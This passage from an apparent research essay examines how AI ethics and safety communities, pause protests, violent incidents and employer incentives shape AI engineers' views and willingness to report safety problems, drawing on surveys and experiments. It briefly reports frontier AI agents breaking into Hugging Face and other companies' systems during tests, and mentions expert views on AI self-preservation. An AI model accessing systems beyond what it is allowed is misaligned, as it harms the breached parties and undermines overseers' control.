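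This is good evidence that outside criticism changed products, because the two companies that had not been criticized sold similar software that performed much worse. The evidence would be stronger if someone had also tested those two earlier, since they may have been improving as well. The engineers who fixed the software need not have changed their views, because the published figure embarrassed their employers and they could improve it by using more varied training photographs.

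The critics also introduced standard ways to document datasets and models. Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets" in 2018, which record where a dataset came from and what it is fit for. A year later Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed "model cards", which list a model's intended uses, its limits and its test results for different groups of people. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, its model card credited Mitchell's paper. Frontier labs now publish much longer "system cards", with chapters on deception and biological weapons, so they use a format from AI ethics to report the results of AI safety tests.

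Engineers follow these norms unevenly. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often skipped those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include an impact statement discussing its possible effects on society, including bad ones. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist, on which researchers could answer that they had not discussed possible harms without having their paper rejected for it.

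AI ethics research has spread well beyond its own conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 65.8% appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences. But 949 of them were about privacy, which engineers also work on because laws and customers demand it, so the total overstates the movement's reach.

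The norms have had less effect on decisions to release a model. Silva reports that most frontier developers' safety frameworks set no level of discrimination at which the company must act. Nvidia's is an exception and sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee for review. At most other developers, an engineer who found that a model gave Black users worse advice about housing could record it in the system card, but the safety framework would not delay the launch. A model that passes a test for mass-casualty risks may still discriminate in ordinary use. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces such gaps to a disagreement over "safety for whom?"

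### Gebru leaves Google

In late 2020 Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, they had written a paper warning that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from the web and produce fluent text without understanding it. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if she didn't get an acceptable answer. She also emailed colleagues complaining about the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

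Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Reviewers for the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency accepted it anyway, and it became one of the field's most famous papers.

About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's treatment of Gebru. Sundar Pichai apologised for an episode that had led some staff to doubt their place at Google, but he did not reinstate her. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her own email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused Mitchell of moving confidential files outside the company. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned soon afterwards.

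Gebru's colleagues could reasonably conclude that seniority, an international reputation and thousands of supporters would not protect a critic. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told the researchers on one paper to "strike a positive tone". Such instructions could make researchers cautious even if they had never heard of Gebru. Nobody seems to have surveyed Google's researchers before and after her departure, so it is not known how many dropped or softened a paper because of it.

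Gebru's later career was more encouraging to dissenters. A year after leaving, she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from foundations, but an unknown engineer who lost a job over a bias report could not expect similar support.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru went on to become a leading critic of AI safety as well as of Google. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the race to build human-level AI grew out of seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

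- transhumanism, which wants to improve human beings through technology
- Extropianism, an optimistic version of it from the 1980s and 1990s
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform everything
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading through space
- the rationalist community
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority

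Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to the eugenics movement. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They also follow people and money from one ideology to the next. Nick Bostrom, for instance, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later helped develop longtermism. In the 1990s he sent the Extropians' mailing list a racist message about intelligence, for which he apologised in 2023. In Silva's account of their argument, believers expect AI to bring either paradise or extinction, and fear of extinction drives them to build it first.

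The personal connections are real. For example, the Turing Church writer who found that he already agreed with e/acc had spent years on the Extropians' lists. But an idea's origins don't show whether it is true, or what its present supporters believe. Huxley also co-wrote a book attacking Nazi racial science. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, has objected that the thesis leaves out the egalitarian side of transhumanism. The acronym also groups Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, with the investors who want to speed it up. Computer scientists were trying to build human-level AI in the 1950s, decades before most of the bundle existed.

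Builders can also rank extinction above discrimination without having come through the Extropians. Silva quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton doing so, and Hinton came to that view after a career in neural networks.

Plenty of engineers could accept Gebru and Torres's practical advice without caring about the history, because the advice doesn't depend on it. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for. Engineers can test a translation program on translation, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. The label "TESCREAL" has persuaded few of its targets. Marc Andreessen responded by adding "TESCREAList" to his online profile.

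### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

The quarrel may discourage safety and ethics researchers from working together. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that matched only by accident, which left 6,442. Their co-authorship network includes only the 4,564 researchers with at least two of these papers.

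Of all the links, 83.1% joined two people on the same side. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% joined two safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages imply that about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If the same people had chosen partners at random, about 51 of every 100 links would have joined people on the same side, so the separation is large, but smaller than 83.1% alone suggests. These estimates assume that each person belongs to only one side, but half of these researchers had used both sets of keywords.

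The study has weaker evidence for its claim that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of researchers sit on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two sides, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of this dependence comes from a few people having many co-authors, as they do in any field.

The two literatures differ in content. Silva found that 77.8% of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11.3% of safety abstracts. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, which class most research on social bias in language models as ethics. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. A student choosing a subject in 2025 would have seen more new work in safety than in ethics.

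People write papers with their supervisors and with colleagues their employer has hired, so the co-authorship network partly reflects who worked in the same place. A safety engineer can use model cards and bias tests, and take both seriously, without ever writing a paper with the people who invented them.

### Protests at the labs

Pause campaigners offer builders no equivalent of the model card. Stop AI, which split from PauseAI over civil disobedience, demands a permanent international ban on human-level and superhuman AI. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's headquarters. UnHerd reports that an investigator walked on stage at a public event in November 2025 to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena for their trial.

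On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had by then left the group, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He gave a security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting, and he also appealed to employees. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) describes him retelling the Bible story in which God agrees to spare Sodom for the sake of ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi also addressed both managers and employees.

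Trazzi stopped after fainting, on the advice of two doctors. Reichstadter lasted 30 days. According to UnHerd, neither company responded.

Labs usually answer such demands by saying that stopping alone would achieve nothing. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy in early 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors carried on (Fortune, 2026). Trazzi's next campaign, Stop the AI Race, asks labs to pause only if the others do too, which this argument does not rule out. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had said in January that he would be open to a pause on those terms. The London strikers had asked for much the same thing, but he may have held that view before they arrived, and the promise commits a lab to little while nobody expects the others to keep theirs.

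Turnout has been modest. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, counted dozens of people at the campaign's march in March 2026, while other estimates put turnout at a couple of hundred. Trazzi invited AI company employees to join a later march from OpenAI to Anthropic and City Hall, and to ask the mayor to declare an emergency.

The protests grew more confrontational in November. Police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike there against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. His demands included an end to Anthropic's AI development and, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), the use of at least 80%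 of its cash and revenue to lobby for a treaty. He would stop if the company met any one of his eight conditions (TechSpot, 2026, *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day*). On 2 December he was on his tenth day without food. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) notes that few people who fear an apocalypse seem ready to take drastic measures.

There is hardly any record of how employees reacted to these protests. At a separate demonstration against military AI in 2026, a Platformer reporter saw a few people, apparently OpenAI staff, going in and out and "studiously avoiding eye contact" (*Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*). They may have felt hostile or ashamed, or just been in a hurry.

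### The attack on Altman's home

Companies have reacted more visibly to the fear of violence. In November 2025 Sam Kirchner, another co-founder of Stop AI, hit the group's new leader several times after a dispute about money. The leader said Kirchner had told him, "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". The group expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared. A member warned the police that Kirchner might be a danger to AI workers, and OpenAI locked down its offices. WIRED reported that the company advised staff to take off their badges when they went outside.

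Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says officers reportedly found a manifesto in his bag listing other AI executives' names and home addresses. He had written online about the risk of extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and details of his mental health came out in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

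PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in AI safety also quickly condemned it. The people who applauded the attack were mostly outside these groups, and included Instagram users who asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail.

One argument that the movement's language bears some responsibility for violence is that someone who believes a few companies are about to kill everyone may conclude that burning down a house is the lesser evil. Some campaigners had already worried about this. After Kirchner vanished, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, begged people to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, over clips in which, Transformer reports, he said that people ought to go to the labs and "burn them down".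 Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want the companies shut down.

Transformer replies that climate campaigners have warned of catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. This is a reasonable point, though climate campaigners seldom tell people that they have only a few years to live. Almost none of the many people who have heard the warnings about AI have attacked anyone, so the message rarely leads to violence, but it may still have played a part in one troubled man's decision.

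If describing the danger of AI is incitement, the labs' own leaders are guilty of it too. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sherman's remark was different because he told listeners what to do to an occupied building.

### Persuasion or closed ranks?

Campaigners hope that moral pressure will persuade insiders, but others predict that it will unite them against their critics, as criticism sometimes did among Livermore's weapons scientists. The best available comparison is between two people who made nearly the same appeal to the same company. In September 2025, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's employees to stop and went without food for a month. No employee is on record as answering him. When Coxon left Anthropic a year later, he urged others in the industry to rethink their work, and senior colleagues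 had publicly agreed with him by the next day.

The Anthropic employees who agreed with Coxon about the danger were evidently already convinced of it, though they did not agree about leaving. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing advanced AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Most senior staff see the same protesters as everyone else, so their greater concern probably comes from what they know or from what they believed when they joined.

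The comparison supports the idea that builders listen to colleagues more than to strangers, but the two appeals were a year apart. In that year, models became far more capable and broke into real companies' systems during tests, and more than a thousand employees signed a public statement about pacing AI research. Staff might have received Reichstadter more warmly in 2026, although no staff response to Callender's strike was known by early December.

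There is even less evidence that protest hardens anyone's opinions. Telling staff to hide their badges may well make them see campaigners as a threat, and it makes friendly conversation between the two groups less likely. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. He said this five months after the attack on his chief executive's home, so the violence had not prevented him from agreeing with part of the campaigners' case.

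Research on climate protest provides limited evidence of how campaigners affect AI builders. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, suggests in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that AI campaigners could learn from the range of tactics that climate groups use. She and her colleagues found that when Just Stop Oil blocked a British motorway in 2022, people who became more aware of the group also grew more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate one. But they surveyed the general public, and the finding may not apply to oil or AI engineers, who have a salary and a sense of doing decent work to defend.

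A lab could measure the effect of a long protest by anonymously asking its staff, before and after, how worried they are and whether they would say so at work. Anthropic could compare its San Francisco employees, who have spent weeks passing a hunger striker, with colleagues in other cities who have not.

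## Is it the movement, or who joins it and who employs them?

A staff survey might find that engineers with ties to a movement behave differently from their colleagues. That difference could be large even if membership had no effect on anyone, so it would not show that the movement caused it.

Suppose a lab employs 1,000 engineers, and 200 of them belong to a movement concerned about AI risk. Whether or not they are members, cautious engineers report a doubtful test result 70% of the time, and the others 30% of the time. The movement appeals to cautious people, so 150 of the 200 members are cautious, compared with 80 of the 800 non-members.

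| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious engineers | 150, of whom 105 report | 80, of whom 56 report |
| Other engineers | 50, of whom 15 report | 720, of whom 216 report |
| All engineers | 200, of whom 120 report (60%) | 800, of whom 272 report (34%) |

Members report 26 percentage points more often than non-members, but only because more of them are cautious. A cautious engineer who left the movement would still report 70% of the time. A researcher who compared cautious members with cautious non-members would find the same rate in both groups and might conclude that membership has no effect on reporting.

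That conclusion is safe only if the members were already cautious when they joined. Suppose 70 of the 150 became cautious through friends they made in the movement. Without it, the same 200 people would have included 80 cautious engineers and 120 others, and their reporting rate would have been:

(80 × 0.7 + 120 × 0.3) / 200 = 92 / 200 = 46%

The movement would then account for 14 of the 26 points, and selection for the other 12. The table would look the same, and comparing only cautious engineers would still show no effect, because that comparison would leave out the change the movement had made.

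The movement can do harm even when its members report more often than non-members. If loyalty to friends at the lab cut the reporting rate among cautious members from 70% to 60%, members as a whole would report 52.5% of the time. That would still be much higher than the rate for non-members, even though the movement had lowered it. Similarly, if followers of effective accelerationism seldom report doubtful results, the reason may be that engineers who were already relaxed about them like the label.

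### What researchers say they believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about catastrophic risk and found that their answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Experts in the second expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

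The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. It refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for roughly 5% of the variation in answers.

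Field suggests that some sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its premises. But the scepticism could come first, since people who found the first few arguments unconvincing have little reason to learn the vocabulary, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Joining a community could also give someone both the vocabulary and the worry.

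The safety researchers in the sample make these explanations harder to separate. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They also knew the safety terms best, so their answers could produce a correlation across the whole sample even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. All nine of the group's average scores are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that it had only seven people. Most of them had taken part in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey and supported Field. A fellowship chooses people who are interested in a subject and then teaches them its vocabulary, so its members' answers reflect both selection and socialisation.

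Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about AI or other technologies, including one from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly moved, and the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that sceptics change their minds once someone explains the argument, though a year of discussion with friends might change opinions more than five minutes of reading.

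Some concern about catastrophe was common even among people who did not know the terms. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and people in industry rejected that statement even more firmly than the safety researchers did.

### Labs and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to such systems and said they discussed the prospect regularly at work. Academics were more sceptical and more often expected major obstacles.

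The interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. One lab researcher was impressed that the company's leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. A PhD student said that academics who brought up the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had seen firsthand how quickly AI improved and how earlier objections turned out to be wrong. Some lab researchers mentioned that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs. Sceptics pointed out that labs have to please investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

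These explanations could all be true at once, and 25 interviews cannot show how much each contributes. But most of them do not require a movement. A lab can attract believers, encourage them to talk and pay them in shares, while a university department can make the same conversation embarrassing. The four former lab researchers had mixed views about how clear the path was. They may have become more doubtful after leaving, or left partly because of their doubts, but four people are too few to reveal a pattern.

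The way the team found its interviewees matters too. It invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven of them came from literature searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight from conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts made during MATS, the AI safety fellowship that also funded the research. The team asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them, which should have widened the range of opinion. However, the paper lists each person's type of employer but not how the team found them. If most of the lab researchers came through MATS contacts and most of the academics did not, part of the divide between labs and universities could be a divide between people inside and outside the AI safety network.

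A single researcher developed the themes, and the team used the AI model Claude to sort answers into categories for its charts. Nobody checked whether a second person would have identified the same themes.

### Larger surveys

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% thought there was at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues the following summer, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The two results are compatible, because a researcher may put the chance of such an outcome at 10% and still worry more about fraud that is already happening.

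The wording of a question can change the answer. Grace and her colleagues asked some people in which year AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, which gave a wait of 17 years. They asked others how likely this was by particular years, which gave a wait of 34. If a survey of effective altruists and a survey of other engineers used different wording, that alone could create a large gap between their results.

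People also choose whether to answer. Thomas Dietterich, former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. But such a check can only use what researchers know about the people who didn't answer, which seldom includes their opinion of the questions.

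O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main concern (7% compared with 4%). But views on training data differed little by employer. Among academics, 47% thought companies should need explicit permission from the creators of text and images before using them, as did 43% of industry researchers, although such a rule would cost companies far more than universities.

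About half of the survey's respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of work, was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment, and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Effective altruists and accelerationists both tend to expect very powerful AI, so movements may influence people less by persuading them that AGI is coming than by telling them what to do about it. The survey cannot test this because it does not report answers by movement ties. The EA Survey covers effective altruists but has no comparison group of other engineers.

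### What experiments can isolate

Psychologists and economists deal with selection by choosing at random who receives some influence. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike on average in every other respect. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned movement ties among AI builders, but two lines of research on other occupations address similar questions.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told half of them that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it rested on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and showed them a short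 version. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, including one about taking data home to finish some work and one about software that could cheat an inspection, as Volkswagen's had done with emissions tests.

Showing people the code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the case about a responsibility to report, 35 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (71%) chose one particular option, compared with 33 of the 56 who had not (59%). With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 6 points lower among those who had seen the code to 31 points higher. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general reminder.

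After the test, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had been willing to write the cheating software, while some of the other students had. McNamara and his colleagues suggested that real stories might influence developers more than codes of ethics do. They may be right, but students weren't randomly assigned to learn about Volkswagen, and those who follow news about corporate fraud may already have cared more about honesty.

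The result suggests that giving builders a principle may not do much by itself. It is weaker evidence about movements, which also offer friends, a reputation and sometimes a job, because developers who ignored the ACM code in this experiment didn't risk anyone's disapproval.

*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) came closer to testing group identity. The researchers recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. Roughly half answered seven questions about their jobs, such as which bank they worked for, and the rest answered questions about everyday matters, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss could earn about $20, and nobody could check whether a report was true.

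Honest people should win about half of their tosses. The bankers who had answered the everyday questions reported winning 51.6%, which is close enough to be chance. Those reminded of their jobs reported 58.2%. If they lied only about losing tosses, the share of losses they misreported, m, follows from:

0.5 + 0.5m = 0.582, so m ≈ 0.16

They therefore reported about one loss in six as a win. Cohn and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 133 people from other industries, after reminding them of their jobs, and with 222 students, after asking them about banks. Neither group became significantly more dishonest.

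Random assignment rules out one form of selection. Every participant in the main experiment was a banker, so the difference between the groups cannot mean that bankers are less honest than other people. But the difference doesn't show that banking changed anyone. People who already thought of finance as a contest in which clever players bend the rules might have been more likely to become bankers, and the questions might have reminded them of that view. To find out whether they learned it at the bank, researchers would have had to test them before they were hired.

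The finding also did not hold everywhere. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran nearly the same experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Reminding them of their jobs had no significant effect. Among Asia-Pacific bankers who did not know about the earlier research, those reminded of their jobs reported an average of 5.3 wins out of ten, compared with 5.2 for the others. The original study's figures were about 5.8 and 5.2.

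Several differences could explain this. The later study used commercial banks and a maximum prize of about $140 instead of $200. In the Middle East, the reminder may not have worked. To check that bankers were thinking about work, the researchers asked them to complete words such as "_ _ oker", hoping for "broker", but many wrote "cooker", a common local word for a stove. A similar check in the Asia-Pacific group showed that the reminder had worked. The choice of banks may matter most. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that the team approached 27 financial institutions and only two agreed to take part. Banks confident in their culture were probably more willing.

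The two studies suggest that a professional identity can affect honesty in one institution and not in another. A result from Anthropic would therefore be a poor guide to Meta, even if both employed effective altruists. Researchers could still use the method by reminding half of a lab's effective altruists or accelerationists of their movement, asking the other half about television, and then asking everyone how long they would spend on a doubtful safety test. That would show whether thinking about the movement changes a decision, but not whether the movement or an earlier belief created the connection.

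### What employers contribute

A lab pays its staff, manages them, puts them in competition with rivals and gives them reasons to believe the work matters. Any of these could lead staff to act in ways that an outsider attributes to a movement, or could cancel out a movement's influence.

Shares give employees a reason to want the company to grow quickly. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff stood to lose a share sale, which gave people with and without movement ties the same reason to support Sam Altman. Equity can explain a difference between members and non-members only if one group holds more of it. That could happen if a lab recruited heavily from one movement in its early years, when its shares were cheap. Researchers could test the influence of equity by looking at when shares vest. If employees tend to speak out or resign soon after a large block vests, money was probably holding them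 back. If members and non-members show the same pattern, the movement did little to free its members from that pressure.

Competition can make a lab's conduct a poor guide to what its staff believe. Suppose two labs each score 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. A lab that races alone scores 4, while one that slows down alone scores 1. Racing earns a lab one extra point whatever the other does, although both would score higher if they both slowed down. Under these conditions, effective altruists and accelerationists running labs would both choose to race, unless the two labs could make a binding agreement.

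Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view in the industry that progress may have to slow but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the statement on preparing for a possible slowdown. Fortune notes that the signers came from fiercely competing companies and included Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Staff with movement ties may work at all of these companies, but a shared commercial problem is another good explanation for why people at rival firms would ask for the same thing.

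Events can also change minds throughout a lab. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in August 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Around the same time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model. An engineer who became worried that month may have been reacting to the break-in, to Pachocki or to friends in effective altruism, and would have given the same answer to a September survey in each case.

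Managers affect conduct more directly, because they assign work and recommend promotions. The lab researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said their leaders encouraged discussion of AI that improves itself. This could help an engineer raise a doubt, but leaders who welcome general discussion of dangers may still resent a week's delay to a product. Labs could look at engineers who change teams. If the same person reports more problems under one manager than under another, the difference is unlikely to come from their ties to the movement, which they kept when they changed teams.

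Staff also hear a lot from their leaders about the company's purpose. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is confident and about 1,000 words, while Amodei's is full of qualifications and about 10,000 words, but Barkett finds the same structure in both. Each writer denies being a prophet and then predicts the future, presents powerful AI as the next step in human history, and admits risks but keeps the story hopeful. Each also implies that companies like his are essential to a good outcome, without describing them as businesses with something to sell.

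Barkett argues that the resemblance comes partly from the companies' similar positions, since competitors would normally try to sound different. Two essays are thin evidence for that, and Barkett acknowledges that imitation or market pressure may have contributed. The analysis also doesn't show whether employees believe what the essays say. Still, it suggests that effective altruism, which outsiders often credit, isn't the only source of the belief that powerful AI is coming anyway and careful people had better build it. An engineer could have learned that from 80,000 Hours before applying or from the chief executive after starting work. Livermore's scientists likewise absorbed the case for deterrence in a workplace that depended on it.

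### Studies that could separate the causes

One of the best available tests would compare MATS applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, and MATS could already run it. If researchers followed both groups for several years and the accepted applicants became more willing to report problems than the others, the fellowship would be the likely cause.

Researchers would have to combine applicants from several years or several fellowships. Suppose the true reporting rates were 60% for people who narrowly got in and 46% for those who narrowly missed, the same 14-point effect as in the invented lab. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 195 people on each side of the admission cutoff. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026, and only some of those went to borderline candidates.

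Some rejected applicants would also find a place elsewhere, which would make the fellowship look less influential than it was. A fellowship provides training and references as well as a community, so an improvement might come from any of these. A similar study of an ordinary machine-learning fellowship would show what training and references do without a movement. Accelerationists could run their own version by assigning places at a popular hackathon by lottery and surveying all the applicants.

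Researchers would need to ask people who go on to work at a lab the same questions before their first day, several times afterwards and again when they leave. They have to follow individuals because a group's average can change even when nobody's opinion does. Suppose half of a 100-person team is worried about AI risk, and 25 of the worried people resign. The worried share falls from 50% to 33%, which makes it look as if the lab made its staff complacent.

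*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard. One question repeated the wording of the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In other surveys that used the same wording, about 70% of American voters agreed in 2023, compared with roughly 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Reusing a question helps researchers see how unusual an audience is. But people who attend a talk on AI risk have chosen to be there, and a change of opinion right after the event may not last until they have a job.

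Researchers could also test several causes together by giving engineers a written version of the doubtful safety test and changing its details at random. The details could include whether a competitor is launching the next day, whether the manager has asked for extra care, whether the engineer's shares are about to vest, and whether a friend from the movement has asked how the release is going. With enough participants, researchers could see which detail changed decisions most. People may give braver answers in a study than they would act on at work, so researchers should check the results against records of who delayed a release or reported a problem.

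Those records belong to the labs, and a lab with a poor safety culture has the most reason to refuse access, as the banks may have done. Fellowships and student groups could start without the labs' permission, because they know who applied and whom they turned away.

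## Does a shared identity improve or damage judgement about safety?

Proof that a movement makes engineers more cautious would not show that their judgement had improved. Suppose 100 test results look doubtful and ten of them point to real faults. An engineer reports 20 of the results and catches six of the faults. After joining a movement, the same engineer reports 50 and catches nine, which adds three faults caught and 27 false alarms. Catching nine faults with only 20 reports would clearly show better judgement.

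### What a group makes possible

Until recently most academics considered AI safety "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Government science agencies funded little of it. A small community worked on the problem almost alone for close to a decade, and its members could give one another respect they would not have found in a university department. Groups also keep mistaken ideas alive, so the community's persistence doesn't show that its ideas were right, but finding out required someone to keep working on them.

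A group can also make it easier to disagree with an employer. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer aloud. People gave the actors' answer about 37% of the time, though they almost never made mistakes alone. When one actor gave the right answer, people made mistakes about a quarter as often. An engineer with doubts about a release may need just one friend who takes those doubts seriously. But if all the engineer's friends belong to the same movement, they can become the unanimous majority on every other question.

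Useful methods spread quickly among people who know one another. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he likened to three years in other fields. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was much easier to work with people he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

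### Friends as reviewers

Working with friends makes some errors harder to catch. Suppose five reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a paper. If they miss errors independently, all five will miss a given error about once in 400 times (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). But if one error in ten rests on an assumption that all five share, they will all miss those errors, and adding a sixth reviewer from the same circle won't help.

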